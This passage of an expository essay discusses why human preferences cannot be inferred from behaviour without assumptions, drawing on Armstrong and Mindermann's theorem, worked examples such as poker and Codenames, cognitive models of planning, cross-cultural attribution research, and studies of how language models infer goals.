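A model can predict what people do without working the way they do, as Kim and colleagues' imitation network did. An observer could therefore accept a planner only if it goes through roughly the same steps as the person. That requirement may distinguish two planner-reward pairs that have the same policy but describe different processes. *Future directions for ambitious value learning* describes this proposal as looking at the internal structure of the planner, which for people means looking inside their brains. The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't rule this out, because the theorem concerns what can be inferred from the policy, and how someone computes the policy is further evidence.

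### Two programs for one hand of poker

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the idea with Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and must call or fold. The five shared cards are a seven, two tens, a queen and a king. Alice holds two more kings, which gives her a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he has the other two tens. He could hold any of 990 pairs of unseen cards, so she would beat a random hand 989 times in 990, but Bob has been playing very confidently.

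Alice may want to win the money. Or she may want Bob, and hope to charm him by letting him win a big hand. In this situation the two reward functions are exact opposites. If she does whatever serves her goal given her beliefs, her action depends on both:

| | Alice expects to win | Alice expects to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Alice wants money | call | fold |
| Alice wants Bob | fold | call |

*Poker example not deducing someone's preferences* points out that when Alice calls, we learn something about the combination of her belief and her preference, but nothing about either alone.

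Suppose we can read the program that made the decision. It might calculate a number called "probability of winning" from the cards, about 0.999 in this case, and call if the number is above 0.5. Or it might calculate a number with the same name from Bob's behaviour and call if the number is below 0.5. Bob's confidence might bring that number down to 0.2. Both programs call, but Armstrong and Mindermann think it is clear that a player using the first program wants money and a player using the second wants Bob.

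Neither program has a variable for money or for Bob's affection, though. We infer Alice's goal from the direction of the inequality, which requires Armstrong and Mindermann's initial assumption that she is rational given her estimate of Bob's hand. Without that assumption, the card-reading program could belong to someone who wants to lose, correctly expects to win, and picks the action that is worse for her goal. If we can trust the variable names, the code shows what Alice believes, but not whether she acts rationally on those beliefs.

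Armstrong accepts in *Figuring out what Alice wants* that we would expect to learn a human Alice's motive by watching her in other situations, such as when Bob flirts with her or when she glimpses his cards. But an agent could want Bob and still act exactly like the money-lover in every situation. We ignore that possibility because it doesn't fit our idea of a human being, so we are already requiring her planner to resemble ours.

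### What do the variables mean?

A brain's internal states don't come with labels for what they represent. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes the classical symbol grounding problem as the question of whether the internal representations of a symbolic AI system can have meaning that doesn't depend on somebody's interpretation. To understand a human, Alice, we would have to solve this problem for whatever serves as symbols in her brain.

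Renaming a number in the program can reverse the goal we attribute to Alice, even though the code stays the same. Suppose the number computed from Bob's behavior falls as he looks more confident, and Alice calls when it is low. If the number represents her chance of winning, she is calling when she expects to lose. But she may think that Bob is a bluffer and that his confidence means he has a poor hand. The number is then better described as Bob's chance of winning, and she is calling to take his money.

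*Figuring out what Alice wants part II* discusses a similar program and suggests looking at how its estimate changes with experience. Suppose Bob plays confidently and then shows a strong hand. If the number for confident play falls afterwards, it is probably an estimate of Alice's chance of winning, and if it rises, probably of Bob's. It would also help to know whether the number rises when Alice's cards are better.

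This test assumes that Alice learns in the right direction, but she may not. In the same post, she plays Codenames, a game in which one player gives a clue and a teammate guesses which word it refers to. Bob says "aquatic" to indicate "dolphin". Alice consults her model of how Bob associates words and chooses "New York", and every later clue makes the model worse. Taken alone, the model would be better described as a reversed model of Bob, and Alice would seem to be losing on purpose. But suppose it belongs to a larger model that she uses whenever she sees Bob or thinks about him, and that clearly represents him in other ways. Those other connections could still justify calling it a model of Bob, and Armstrong thinks we could then say that she is trying to understand him and failing.

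Armstrong's *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically* treats grounding as a question of how well a particular internal variable tracks a particular thing. The philosopher John Searle argued that a thermostat has no beliefs about temperature, which Armstrong explains by saying that its internal variables correlate poorly with temperature. This approach suits beliefs, because we can compare a card player's estimate of winning with how the hands turn out. It is harder to apply to rewards, because there is nothing outside the person to compare them with. If some brain activity increases whenever a person eats chocolate, and the person keeps eating it, the activity could represent pleasure in someone who seeks pleasure or displeasure in someone who seeks displeasure.

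Armstrong's own proposal starts from people's mental models of real and imagined situations, in which they mark some outcomes as better than others. In the discussion of *Figuring out what Alice wants*, he calls these marked models proto-preferences. He acknowledges that using them requires the normative assumption that they correspond to the person's actual preferences once we reconcile the conflicts among them.

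A critic in the same discussion replied that we would still have to decide which models and marks belong to the person. A woman who imagines what her brother would think of a job offer has a model of his likes and dislikes in her head, and we could mistake his preferences for hers. We would also have to decide whether reflexes express values. Armstrong thinks they don't, though people's attitudes to their own reflexes do. The critic expected most neuroscientists to say that nobody could make the necessary measurements within ten years, but was more optimistic about this approach to value learning than about any other.

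### A program with nothing more to read

Sometimes even an agent's complete program is not enough to identify its goal. The button-pressing agent described earlier has two buttons, A and B, and Armstrong lists three natural reward functions for it. Suppose the agent begins by pressing A and runs for 100 turns, and an outside observer presses the switch once, after turn 60.

| Reward function | Total reward | What the switch does |
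|---|---|---|
| One point for each press of A | 60 | Overrides the agent |
| One point for each press of B | 40 | Frees the agent from a constraint |
| One point for A after an even number of switches, or for B after an odd number | 100 | Changes what the agent enjoys |

A reader asked why the three in the table were more natural than a constant reward or one point for every press of either button, both of which are also compatible with the behaviour. The three seem natural because each resembles something that can happen to a person, such as release from a tedious social obligation.

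The agent only has to remember whether the observer has pressed the switch an odd or even number of times. It has no expectations that could be wrong, and it doesn't compare alternatives. In the Codenames example, we could defend a name for one part of Alice's program by pointing to the parts around it, but this agent has no other parts. If we require human-like processing, we can't choose among the three reward functions and should probably conclude that the method doesn't apply.

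People are more complicated, which should help distinguish the interpretations. If surgery had overridden a person's preferences, the person might still have plans for the old goal or be surprised by their own actions. Either would be evidence for the first interpretation over the third.

### Is a double negative physically different?

The commenter Veedrac questioned whether a maximiser and its negative differ at all. A chess program could assign a high reward to winning and search for the moves with the highest reward. A second program could assign a low reward to winning and search for the moves with the lowest. Both use one number format for rewards and another for everything else. On an ordinary computer, the two programs store different numbers and compare them differently. But if the second program ran on a machine that reversed the sign convention for rewards, the same wires would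 carry the same signals as when the first program runs on the ordinary computer.

In that case, we can't determine from the internal organisation which description is right, because the same physical process fits both. To tell the programs apart, we would have to know the machine's sign convention. Yet an assistant maximising the reward function from one description would do the opposite of one maximising the reward function from the other.

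Veedrac, whom Armstrong quotes in his reply, *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, accepted that simplicity can't distinguish a planner and reward from their negatives. But Veedrac thought this didn't show that a physical person who competently pursues good outcomes is as simple as one who pursues bad outcomes and consistently fails. Veedrac compared this with descending a mountain. On a map of heights, a program that goes downhill is about as simple as one that reverses all the heights and goes uphill. But a ball will roll down a real mountain by itself, and it is hard to think of an equally simple device that climbs an upside-down copy. If good and bad experiences differ physically in a similar way, the two kinds of person might not be equally simple either.

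Brains do have more structure than the chess program. Signals that guide a person's choices may also affect what they learn, how their face looks and what they say about their feelings. Reversing the sign therefore requires interpreting smiles as distress and "I enjoyed that" as a complaint. But a single reversal, applied consistently, does all of this and adds very little complexity. We reject it because we already know what smiles and English words mean. The brain's organisation helps because it connects many signals, so if we know the sign of one, we can work out the others.

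Veedrac hoped to get that first sign from conscious experience. On this view, misery is bad in itself, so a machine that understood what misery is like wouldn't need to assume that people dislike it. Veedrac compared this to temperature, where we can assign higher numbers to hotter things or to colder ones without changing which things are hot. Armstrong denies that preferences are facts about people in this sense. Even if Veedrac is right, nobody knows how to recognise misery from neural activity without relying on behaviour or reports. Veedrac also admitted being unable to explain why evolution made animals avoid bad experiences, when it could perhaps have made them seek such experiences out.

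### Mistakes as economical thinking

Some restrictions use general facts about cognition and don't require us to interpret neurons. Resource rationality is the idea that people make the best use of limited computation. On this account, a person chooses the way of thinking c that maximises

expected reward(c) − cost(c),

so a mistake can be the result of a shortcut that was worth taking.

Suppose exercise would be better than television by 0.2 on half of a person's evenings and worse by 0.2 on the rest, and telling which is which takes some thought. Thinking about it would gain the person an average of 0.1 per evening. If the effort lowers the value of an evening by 0.15, the best policy is to watch television every evening without thinking. If a friend does the thinking and sends a message on the good evenings, the person should exercise on those evenings. Someone who always prefers television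 would ignore the messages, and so would someone whose planner has a fixed bonus for television larger than 0.2.

Resource rationality rules out minimisers. Finding the worst action takes as much effort as finding the best, so nobody who limits their effort for the sake of reward would look for it. This class of planners therefore passes the negation test, but only because its definition includes the assumption that people think in order to get more reward. It doesn't exclude the reward function that gives 1 for whatever the person does, since someone with that goal achieves it perfectly and needs hardly any thought. If we can also set the penalty for thinking as high as we like, almost any habit becomes optimal, so we would need separate evidence of its size, for example from how long people deliberate when we know what is at stake.

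Some habits that don't look economical today might have been economical in the environments where humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann consider using this idea to explain biases and to obtain a prior over human planners, but they think doing so would be extremely difficult in practice. They also object that the approach assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they say is certainly false.

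The assumption enters when we call a habit optimal, because we must say what it was optimal for. Natural selection favours traits that lead to more surviving descendants, so the calculation uses descendants as the reward. A taste for sugar then makes sense as a rule for a world in which sweet food was scarce. But by the same measure, a monk who is happy with his life is making an enormous mistake. We could use what we know about evolution to interpret the wasp in the sugar trap without much risk, because nobody needs to serve a wasp's goals as distinct from its biological function. For people, that distinction matters a great deal. We could instead use evolution only to suggest which kinds of thinking people find easy, and leave their goals open, but then we would lose the argument that their biases were once optimal.

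### Search that stops early

People rarely plan all the way to a goal before they start moving. We can model a person as someone who searches ahead until they reach a limit on effort, follows the most promising partial plan, and then searches again from where they end up. They judge which plan is most promising using a heuristic, a rough guess at how far each position is from the goal. This model separates effort from competence, since a hasty person with a good heuristic may do as well overall as a patient person with a poor one, but the two will make different mistakes.

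For a search budget b and a goal g, the likelihood of one stretch of behaviour is

P(path | g) = Σ P(b) · P(path | g, b),

where the sum runs over the possible budgets. For longer behaviour, we repeat the calculation for each new search.

Suppose a player in a video game wants either a red gem, which is behind a locked door to the right, or a blue gem, which is in the open to the left. The key to the door is also on the left. The player walks right, to the locked door. Suppose that 40 per cent of searches are short, and that a player who wants the red gem goes straight to the door after 90 per cent of short searches, because they overlook the lock. After a long search, they do this only 5 per cent of the time. Then

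P(door first | red) = 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.39.

Suppose the probability is 0.05 for a player who wants the blue gem, however long they search. If we initially thought both goals were equally likely, the probability that the player wants the red gem is now 0.39 / (0.39 + 0.05), or about 89 per cent. An observer who assumed that all searches were long would assign 0.05 to both goals and learn nothing. If the player then goes back for the key, which is nine times as likely for someone who wants the red gem, the probability rises to almost 99 per cent.

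So far this is another class of planners fitted to behaviour, like Jacob and colleagues' search budgets. It becomes a claim about cognition when we also use it to predict other things, such as the timing of players' moves. Players who search longer should hesitate before they set off, and players who overlooked the lock should pause when they reach it. A player who went to the door to check whether it was locked would take the same route but might not pause.

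We can use such evidence to identify which search procedure people use, but not the sign of the goal. The model assumes that players look for ways to get what they want. A model with both the planner and the goal reversed would predict the same route and the same pause at the door.

### Plans made of smaller plans

People also divide large goals into smaller ones. Someone who wants to get fit might decide to join a gym, which means finding one nearby and a free evening to go. Armstrong and Mindermann mention work by Cundy and Filan that adds the biases of such hierarchical planning to models of behaviour.

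Suppose a woman drives to a shop via the railway station, which takes nine minutes, when a direct road would take six. If she were Boltzmann-rational in choosing between whole routes, with β = 1 and each minute reducing her utility by one unit, she would take the longer route only about 5 per cent of the time. If she takes it every week, she may like passing the station, or she may know the way from home to the station and from the station to the shop, and combine the two without ever considering the direct road. We could tell the difference by giving her directions for the direct road. She would probably take it if she had overlooked it, but not if she enjoyed the detour.

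Hierarchy also offers a way to separate poor skill from unusual goals. Someone who loses every race in a driving game could be driving badly or trying to lose. If they also take corners badly when exploring the map or chasing another car, the simplest explanation is that they steer badly whatever their goal, and winning is then a plausible goal for the races. This resembles Shah and colleagues' assumption that a person plans in the same way in every task, but it is easier to believe because it applies only to steering. It still requires us to know what counts as taking a corner badly, since a person who hits the barrier in all three activities could be a skilled driver who wants to hit it.

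### Inferring values from other values

Human goals may have a structure of their own. Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, starts from the fact that people care about many things without ever having a chance to show it. He is confident that a cousin of Emmanuel Macron, whom he has never met, doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. He infers this from other things the cousin probably values, such as health, rather than from the cousin's behaviour towards scorpions.

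Many researchers think that human values are too complicated to predict in this way. De Font-Reaulx replies that people value most things partly for their expected effects on other things. If r(o) is the value an outcome o has for its own sake, its total value is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x),

where the sum runs over the other outcomes x that o affects. In the simple version of his formula, the impact is the expected value associated with x if o happens, minus the same quantity if o doesn't happen. This reduces to

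Impact(o, x) = [V(x) − V(not x)] × [P(x | o) − P(x | not o)].

The probabilities are the person's own beliefs. In his example, Miriam gets a flu vaccine. Suppose she values having flu at −10 and not having it at 0, and thinks the vaccine lowers her risk from 40 to 10 per cent. The impact of the vaccine is then −10 × (0.1 − 0.4) = 3, so she values it at 3 even if she places no value on the vaccination itself. If she were immune to flu, the impact would be zero.

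If we know Miriam's beliefs, we can also infer her values from her choices. If she accepts a vaccination that causes her one unit of inconvenience, avoiding flu must be worth at least 1/0.3, or about 3.3 units, to her. With a standard inverse reinforcement learning method, we might infer only that she finds being vaccinated rewarding. De Font-Reaulx points out that this would misdescribe her psychology and give us no information about her attitude to flu. Similarly, an ordinary utility function can represent that she values both being vaccinated and avoiding flu, but not that she values the first because of the second.

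This restriction is useful, but its strength depends on how many things people value for their own sake. If any outcome can have its own r(o), Miriam may simply like vaccinations, and her choice implies nothing about flu. De Font-Reaulx cites neuroscience studies that explain motivation by expected-value calculations in a common currency. These studies are evidence that people calculate something like V, but they don't show how many basic values people have. We also need to know what people believe, as with Carl and Dora's views on exercise.

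The structure doesn't determine the sign of the values either, because reversing every basic value r reverses every V and keeps the relations between them the same. De Font-Reaulx avoids this problem by assuming that people act to achieve what they want. Once we have some reason to think that Miriam dislikes being ill, we can infer how she values vaccines, scorpions and disasters that have never happened. He cites a similar chain from David Hume, in which a man exercises to stay healthy and wants to be healthy because sickness is painful, but can give no reason for hating pain.

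### Minds unlike ours

With good enough evidence about how people think, we could exclude most of the contrived planners. People form expectations and change their plans when those expectations change, and nothing about an indifferent planner requires this. It would also be strange if someone had no preferences on weekdays and, at weekends, wanted only to do whatever they do. But we might still misjudge which thoughts express a person's own values, or where a false belief ends and an unusual preference begins. We would also need an assumption about the sign of the reward. And, as Kokotajlo suggested, there may be no part of the brain that corresponds to a reward function.

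All of this relies on knowing roughly how the agent thinks, and we know that best for people because we are people. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong describes empathy as machinery we evolved to model other humans. It seems simple to us because we already have it, and it works well on other people because they have it too. Our ancestors also applied it to the weather, which they explained as the work of gods. "Thor is angry" is an easy thought for a human, but it is a far more complicated explanation of lightning than electromagnetism. Armstrong argues that treating humans as fully rational might be simpler for a machine without our empathy than explaining them as we do.

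If Alice is human, we have grounds to reject the hypothesis that she wants Bob but always acts as if she wanted money, because such a human would be bizarre. We don't have those grounds if she is an alien or a machine, because we don't know what is normal for her kind. Requiring human-like planning would also force us to deny that AlphaGo's purely reactive network wants to win, however well that description predicts its moves. We could relax the requirement for AlphaGo, but then we would have to decide which other planners to allow, and we couldn't use what we know about human thinking to decide.

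## Relying on the priors that people share

People routinely work out what others want, usually without noticing. A customer in a café looks round and lifts an empty glass, and a waiter brings water. Anyone at the next table would have made the same guess, and the customer would say it was right. Armstrong admits that his own theorem seemed wrong to him at first for this sort of reason. The theorem seems to rule out something we do every day. We can estimate what people want by watching them, they often agree with our estimates, and the estimates help us predict what they will do next.

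Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the theorem applies to human observers too. If people still reach similar conclusions, they must share expectations about what people tend to want and how they tend to go wrong, as well as a preference for simple explanations. They can't have got those expectations from watching behaviour alone. Children may learn some from their parents, but then they are copying an interpretation that somebody already had.

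### Similar observers, similar answers

Armstrong later sketched how this could work. Each person has an empathy module E, which takes someone's history of behaviour and returns an estimate of their preferences. Each person also has a prediction module P, which takes that estimate and returns a forecast of what the person will do. Evolution is too lazy, as Armstrong puts it, to vary these modules much from one human to the next. So if h is the behaviour of a person K, two observers H and J will get similar answers. K can also apply the module to K's own deliberations, which we can call i, and will get a similar answer again:

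E_H(h) ≈ E_J(h) ≈ E_K(i).

Suppose two friends see someone watch television every evening. Both guess that the person would rather exercise but can't get going. The person agrees, remembering putting on running shoes and taking them off again. The friends' prediction modules then forecast that the person would come along if offered a lift to the gym. Armstrong expects such forecasts to be fairly good, because E and P evolved together.

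Observers may agree with one another, and their attributions may predict behaviour, without those attributions being correct. Suppose a species had a reversed empathy module, E′(h) = −E(h), and a prediction module that reversed the sign back, P′(R) = P(−R). As in the negation test, the two signs cancel, so its forecasts would be the same as ours. Members of this species would agree with one another, and each would agree with the others about itself. But a waiter of this species would think that the customer with the empty glass wanted to stay thirsty and was going about it badly, so if he wanted to help, he would take the glass away.

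Each claim needs its own evidence. We can test whether observers agree by comparing judgments they made independently, and whether they predict well by checking what the person does next. To test whether they are right about the goal, we need cases in which we know the goal in some other way, for example because an experimenter paid people to pursue it, and even then we assume that they wanted the money.

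A commenter on Armstrong's post thought that this sets too strict a standard for "correct". He compared values to the files on a computer. A simulation of every particle in the machine would include no reference to files, and by changing a few words in the theorem one could "prove" that computers don't have any. We talk about files because it helps us predict what the computer will do, and the same may be true of values. As a rough definition of values, he suggested that a person's actual behaviour serves their values better than most of the other things they could have done.

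The comparison is good, but the engineers who designed the file system can say what counts as a file. Nobody designed human values, so we have to choose how to define them. The commenter's definition again assumes that people are competent, which leads us to misjudge lazy people.

### What infants and adults expect

Some shared expectations appear in infancy. György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and their colleagues (1995) showed one-year-olds a cartoon in which a small circle jumped over a block to reach a large circle. Once the infants had lost interest, the researchers took the block away. The infants then looked longer when the small circle made the same jump than when it went straight across, even though only the straight path was new to them. Infants tend to look longer at things that surprise them, so these infants seem to have expected the circle to take the shortest available route. Infants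 who had first watched the same jumps with the block out of the way showed no such preference.

This expectation breaks the symmetry between a goal and its opposite, since something that wanted to avoid the large circle would not take a short path to it. It is good evidence that people share an assumption about agents before they have had much chance to learn one from their culture. But it isn't evidence that the assumption is true, because the infants applied it to a drawing, which has no goals.

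Adults use a similar assumption to make finer judgements. In *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) showed people an animated figure moving around a small map with three possible destinations. They stopped the animation at various points and asked how likely each destination was to be the figure's goal. They compared these ratings with those of a model that assumes the figure plans almost optimally and uses Bayes' rule to infer its goal. The model's ratings were close to people's, especially when it allowed the figure to change goals on the way.

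*Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger set of judgements that Jern and colleagues collected. Observers saw 47 decisions in which somebody chose a bundle of items that included an item X over other bundles. The observers didn't know what any item was worth to the person choosing, and had to rank the decisions by how strongly each suggested that the person liked X. The items were candies in one version, with 43 observers, and electric shocks in another, with 42.

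The same choice can mean different things in the two versions. Suppose someone takes X and leaves a bundle containing both A and B. If these are candies, the person gave up two for one, so they must like X a good deal. If they are shocks, anyone would rather have one than two. We can put numbers on this by assuming that the person is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 and that A and B have equal values:

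| Items | Value of A and of B | Value of X | Chance of choosing X over A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candies | 1 | 1 | 27% |
| Candies | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| Shocks | −1 | −1 | 73% |
| Shocks | −1 | 0 | 88% |

Adding one point to the value of X makes the choice almost twice as likely for candies but only 1.2 times as likely for shocks, so the choice is much better evidence about X in the candy version. An observer can see this only by assuming that people like candy and dislike shocks. This is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, but it is so widely shared that people hardly notice making it.

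The observers' average ranking correlated at 0.98 with the best rational models for candies and at 0.93 for shocks, but averaging can remove much of the disagreement between individuals. If each observer's scores correlated at only 0.5 with a common pattern, and the observers departed from that pattern independently, the average of 43 observers would still correlate with it at about 0.97. So the experiment shows a common pattern, but two people chosen at random might differ a lot.

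A model's fit to the observers' judgements also can't show whether the observers were right. They saw only the choices, so they would have given the same rankings if the other person had picked the same bundles by tossing a coin. The same is true of judgements about the animated figure on the map. When a model of rational planning fits people's judgements, we learn that people assume others plan rationally.

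### Errors that observers share

There are reasons to think that people overestimate one another's rationality. Liu and colleagues also discuss a collection of more than 13,000 choices between gambles, such as $5 for certain or an even chance of $10. People's choices correlated at just 0.48 with the rule of taking the gamble with the higher expected value. A cautious person can sensibly turn down a risky gamble, so breaking this rule isn't always an error. Still, if people choose like this and interpret one another as nearly perfect maximisers, they will sometimes agree in mistaking an error for a preference.

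Another shared error, which psychologists have studied for decades, is the tendency to infer lasting traits from behaviour that the situation can entirely explain. *The Correspondence Bias* (Gilbert and Malone, 1995) describes this tendency. In a 1967 experiment, Jones and Harris had students read essays for or against Fidel Castro. Even students who believed that the writer had been told which side to take tended to think that the writer of a pro-Castro essay was more favourable to Castro. This kind of case tests correctness, because an essay written to order is weak evidence of its author's opinions.

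Observers from different cultures make this inference to different degrees. The psychologist Joan Miller (1984) asked people in the United States and India to explain other people's actions, including bad behaviour. One American said that a colleague had taken credit for his ideas because the colleague was selfish. According to a summary by the Goethe-Institut, American participants referred to the wrongdoer's personality in 45 per cent of their explanations of wrongdoing and to the context in 15 per cent, while Indian participants referred to personality in 15 per cent and to context in 32 per cent. A textbook from Lumen Learning reports that the two countries differed among 15-year-olds and adults but not among children of 8 and 11, which suggests that the differences are learned.

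The disagreement in these figures is about personality and context, not about planners and rewards. Personality covers both what someone wants ("he is selfish") and how they fail to get it ("he is lazy"). An explanation from context adds something that the observer left out of the environment. If a person watches television every evening, one observer might blame laziness, and another might point out that the person works ten hours a day and lives an hour from the nearest gym. Someone who wanted to help would offer encouragement in the first case and a lift to the gym in the second, but neither observer would conclude that the person hates television.

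In later work, Morris and Peng (1994) found that American and Chinese students differed in how they explained social events but not physical ones (*Culture and Cause*). *Culture and Causal Cognition* reports that East Asians explain behaviour through complex interactions between a person's dispositions and the context, while Americans often see behaviour as flowing directly from dispositions. So East Asian observers also use dispositions, but expect them to explain less on their own.

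Some explanations of behaviour differ more radically. Lillard (1997), in *Other Folks' Theories of Mind and Behavior*, argues that what academics call "the" theory of mind is a European-American one, in a version that appeals to scientifically minded academics. The Ilongot of the Philippines have a concept called *rinawa*, which covers thought and feeling but also health, fertility and social relations. Plants have it, and old people have very little. Lillard also mentions a Baining man who explained his own conduct by saying that a ghost had taken control of him. If he is right, we can't infer what he wants from that behaviour. An observer who doesn't believe in ghosts could see the same actions and disagree with him completely about his goals.

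Lillard thinks that researchers who study only one culture may mistake what children learn for what they would have developed anyway. This is a problem for Armstrong's sketch, which attributes the similarity between people's modules mostly to evolution. The infants' expectation of efficiency may well be innate. But to tell a lazy person from a busy one, we need habits for dividing blame between a person and their circumstances, and those habits seem to develop later and vary across cultures.

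### "I wish I were exercising"

The observers so far have only watched people, but in practice we can also ask people what they want. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's criticism, a commenter argued that Armstrong and Mindermann had proved the wrong theorem, because we also hear what people say about themselves. For example, people say that if they were more rational they would be exercising instead of watching television, or that their reward function is certainly not empty. The commenter thought that we can use such remarks to divide the behaviour into a planner and a reward function, and so rule out the degenerate pairs.

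Armstrong answered that making a claim is itself an action, and that we have to decide whether the speaker is telling the truth. We also need to know what the words mean, which brings back the problem of grounding the symbols in somebody's brain.

Adding speech to the policy illustrates his point. The person in our example now watches television every evening and says, "I wish I were exercising." The indifferent planner can return both actions while ignoring its reward. The greedy planner can produce the same behavior from a reward function that gives 1 for watching television while saying those words. An agent with an empty reward function could even say, "My reward function is not empty."

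To learn something from the remark, we need to know how often people make it when it is true and when it is false. Suppose we start out thinking that the person is equally likely to prefer either activity, as we did after a million evenings when the bonus for laziness could be anything up to 0.5. Consider three views of what people say:

| Would say it if they prefer exercise | Would say it if they prefer television | Probability that this person prefers exercise |
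|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 75% |
| 40% | 40% | 50% |
| 30% | 60% | 33% |

On the first view, people are mostly sincere. On the second, they say such things out of politeness, regardless of what they want. The third might appeal to a cynic who thinks contented television watchers feel the most need to apologise. Hearing the remark every evening won't tell us which view is right, because a person who says it for show can go on doing so for years. We would have to compare what people say with what they want, and we don't have a separate record of what they want.

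Testimony still helps much more than observing someone's behaviour for another thousand evenings. We can check many of a person's statements against the world, such as that it is raining, that the gym shuts at nine or that they will be home by six, and so learn what their words mean and how often they tell the truth. We can then reasonably expect them to be fairly truthful about their wishes too. This step goes beyond the evidence, because we can't check a wish as we check the weather, and people have more reason to flatter themselves about their wishes. But most of us would accept it, and anyone who does can dismiss the indifferent planner after one conversation.

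The commenter and Armstrong therefore disagree less than they appear to. The commenter accepted that the theorem would apply to a mind picked at random from all possible minds. But he thought that with a mind that evolved in our universe, even an alien one, we could use what we know about evolution and any statements the mind seemed to make. Armstrong would count the rule for interpreting those statements as an assumption that we can't get from observation alone.

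Sincere people can also be wrong about themselves. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's assessments of their own values change even with the order of the questions, and that people are partly blind to their own biases. The person in our example might say "I wish I were exercising" after a question about their health and "I need my evenings to relax" after a question about their job. We could believe both statements and still not know which activity to encourage.

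### Can a machine learn the prior from us?

If people share the necessary assumptions, perhaps nobody has to write them down explicitly. Novels, newspapers and advice columns often explain why people did things. Large language models, which learn by predicting large amounts of text, could learn the assumptions from these explanations.

Liu and colleagues tested this in the spring of 2024 by giving five models versions of the two tasks described above. For the gambles, they asked the models to predict what people would choose. For the candies and shocks, they asked which of two decisions more strongly suggested that the person liked X, and built a ranking from the answers to all 1,081 pairs. The best-matching model on the second task was OpenAI's GPT-4o. When it reasoned step by step before answering, its results were as follows:

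| What Liu and colleagues compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o's inferences and people's inferences, candies | 0.97 |
| GPT-4o's inferences and people's inferences, shocks | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o's inferences and the best rational model, shocks | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o's predictions and people's actual gambles | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o's predictions and the higher expected value | 0.94 |
| People's actual gambles and the higher expected value | 0.48 |

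The model drew much the same conclusions from choices as people do. In the shock version, its conclusions were closer to people's than to the rational model's, so it may have learned some human habits of interpretation as well as the general assumption of rationality. Without step-by-step reasoning, the correlations with people fell to 0.65 for candies and 0.51 for shocks.

GPT-4o's predictions were much worse, because it greatly overestimated how rationally people choose between gambles. When Liu and colleagues asked it to predict monkeys' choices instead, its answers became less rational and closer to people's actual choices. The overestimate may arise partly because writers and editors remove mistakes from text before models are trained on it.

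These results show that a model can match our judgements about what choices reveal and still predict choices poorly. Liu and colleagues recommend training separate models, one to match what people expect of each other and one to match what they do. A machine meant to serve people's goals has a different task, because it must know what they want even when their behaviour and other people's expectations of them are both misleading. We have large data sets of choices and of opinions about choices, but it is hard to say what a data set of correct answers about what people want would contain.

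The candy task also doesn't test how a model interprets mistakes, since the observers had no way to tell whether a choice was a mistake. An experiment in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) comes closer to testing this. An agent walks towards one of several restaurants, and learns whether each is open only when that restaurant comes into view. If it heads for one restaurant, sees that it is closed and eats at another, the direction it first took is better evidence of its preferences than where it ate. The method used a language model to propose possible preferences and judge how likely each action would be under them, then combined the results using Bayes' rule. It inferred preferences better than language models did on their own.

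*Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly* (2025) uses a language model to build a model of a rational agent for each new situation.

The language model supplies the shared prior over goals. For someone walking through town, it is likely to generate the goal of getting lunch and unlikely to generate the goal of taking exactly the steps they take. The researchers supply the assumption about the planner by modeling the person as roughly rational, with mistakes that come from false beliefs. If a person walks past an open restaurant they would have loved because they always turn left, the method provides no more basis than Boltzmann choice does for attributing this to habit.

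Goals that people hide are harder to recognise. *How Well Can Vison-Language Models Understand Humans' Intention?* (2025) tested four models that can interpret pictures. The ones based on GPT recognised praying, compassion and bullying, among other things, but none of the four could tell when a person intended to cheat in an exam. A cheat tries to look like an ordinary candidate, and a human invigilator spots the difference partly by knowing why people cheat. These were early 2025 models, some of them small, so current ones may well do better.

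Humans may have a further advantage because, in Armstrong's sketch, we understand others with machinery that also works on ourselves, so we can ask what we would want in their place. A language model that tried this might get the wrong answer. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let people and five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, choose their own goals in a learning task. People explored gradually and differed from one another. Most of the models either kept exploiting one solution or performed surprisingly badly, and copies of the same model varied little. This suggests that a model shouldn't use itself as a guide to what people want, though it doesn't show that the model misreads people, since it can recognise goals that it wouldn't choose.

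Even a close match on one task may not carry over to another. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) warns that matching choices alone don't establish that the same mechanism produced them in models and people. Two observers with similar brains who agree about a hundred cases will probably agree about the next one. We have less reason to expect this of a person and a language model, particularly if the next case is unlike anything in the model's training data.

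The prior a machine learns would also depend on whose judgments it learns from. Morris and Peng found that English-language newspapers explained crimes more by the criminal's character, and Chinese-language newspapers explained the same crimes more by the situation. Models trained on the two sets of papers would learn different habits of explanation. Labels from human judges raise the same problem. Suppose that 80 per cent of the labels come from people like Miller's American adults, who explained wrongdoing by personality 45 per cent of the time, and 20 per cent come from people like her Indian adults, who did so 15 per cent of the time. A model that reproduced the overall frequencies would explain wrongdoing by personality 39 per cent of the time, which is much closer to the American figure.

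### Where the shared prior gives out

Armstrong concludes that his theorem and the objection to it are both right. Nobody can infer preferences from behaviour without assumptions, but people can do it with the assumptions they share. He thinks the objection matters more when humans judge other humans, and that trusting one's gut is a good way to proceed there. He gives the theorem more weight when someone is programming a powerful AI that could change the world in strange ways.

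One of his reasons is that the modules work well only in typical situations. He considers the Star Trek universe much more typical than seventh-century China, because its aliens are slight exaggerations of modern humans, while people in seventh-century China had very different ideas about society, hierarchy and good behaviour. Even those people are very typical compared with the minds that could exist. If people alter themselves at will, or merge with machines, he expects our empathy and predictions to start failing.

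Another reason is that the modules are similar but not identical, and Armstrong cites Miller's results as an example of differences between cultures. These differences may not matter much in everyday life. An American and an Indian observer would both bring the customer some water. They might disagree about whether to punish a colleague who stole an idea, but they could discuss it, and the colleague could explain.

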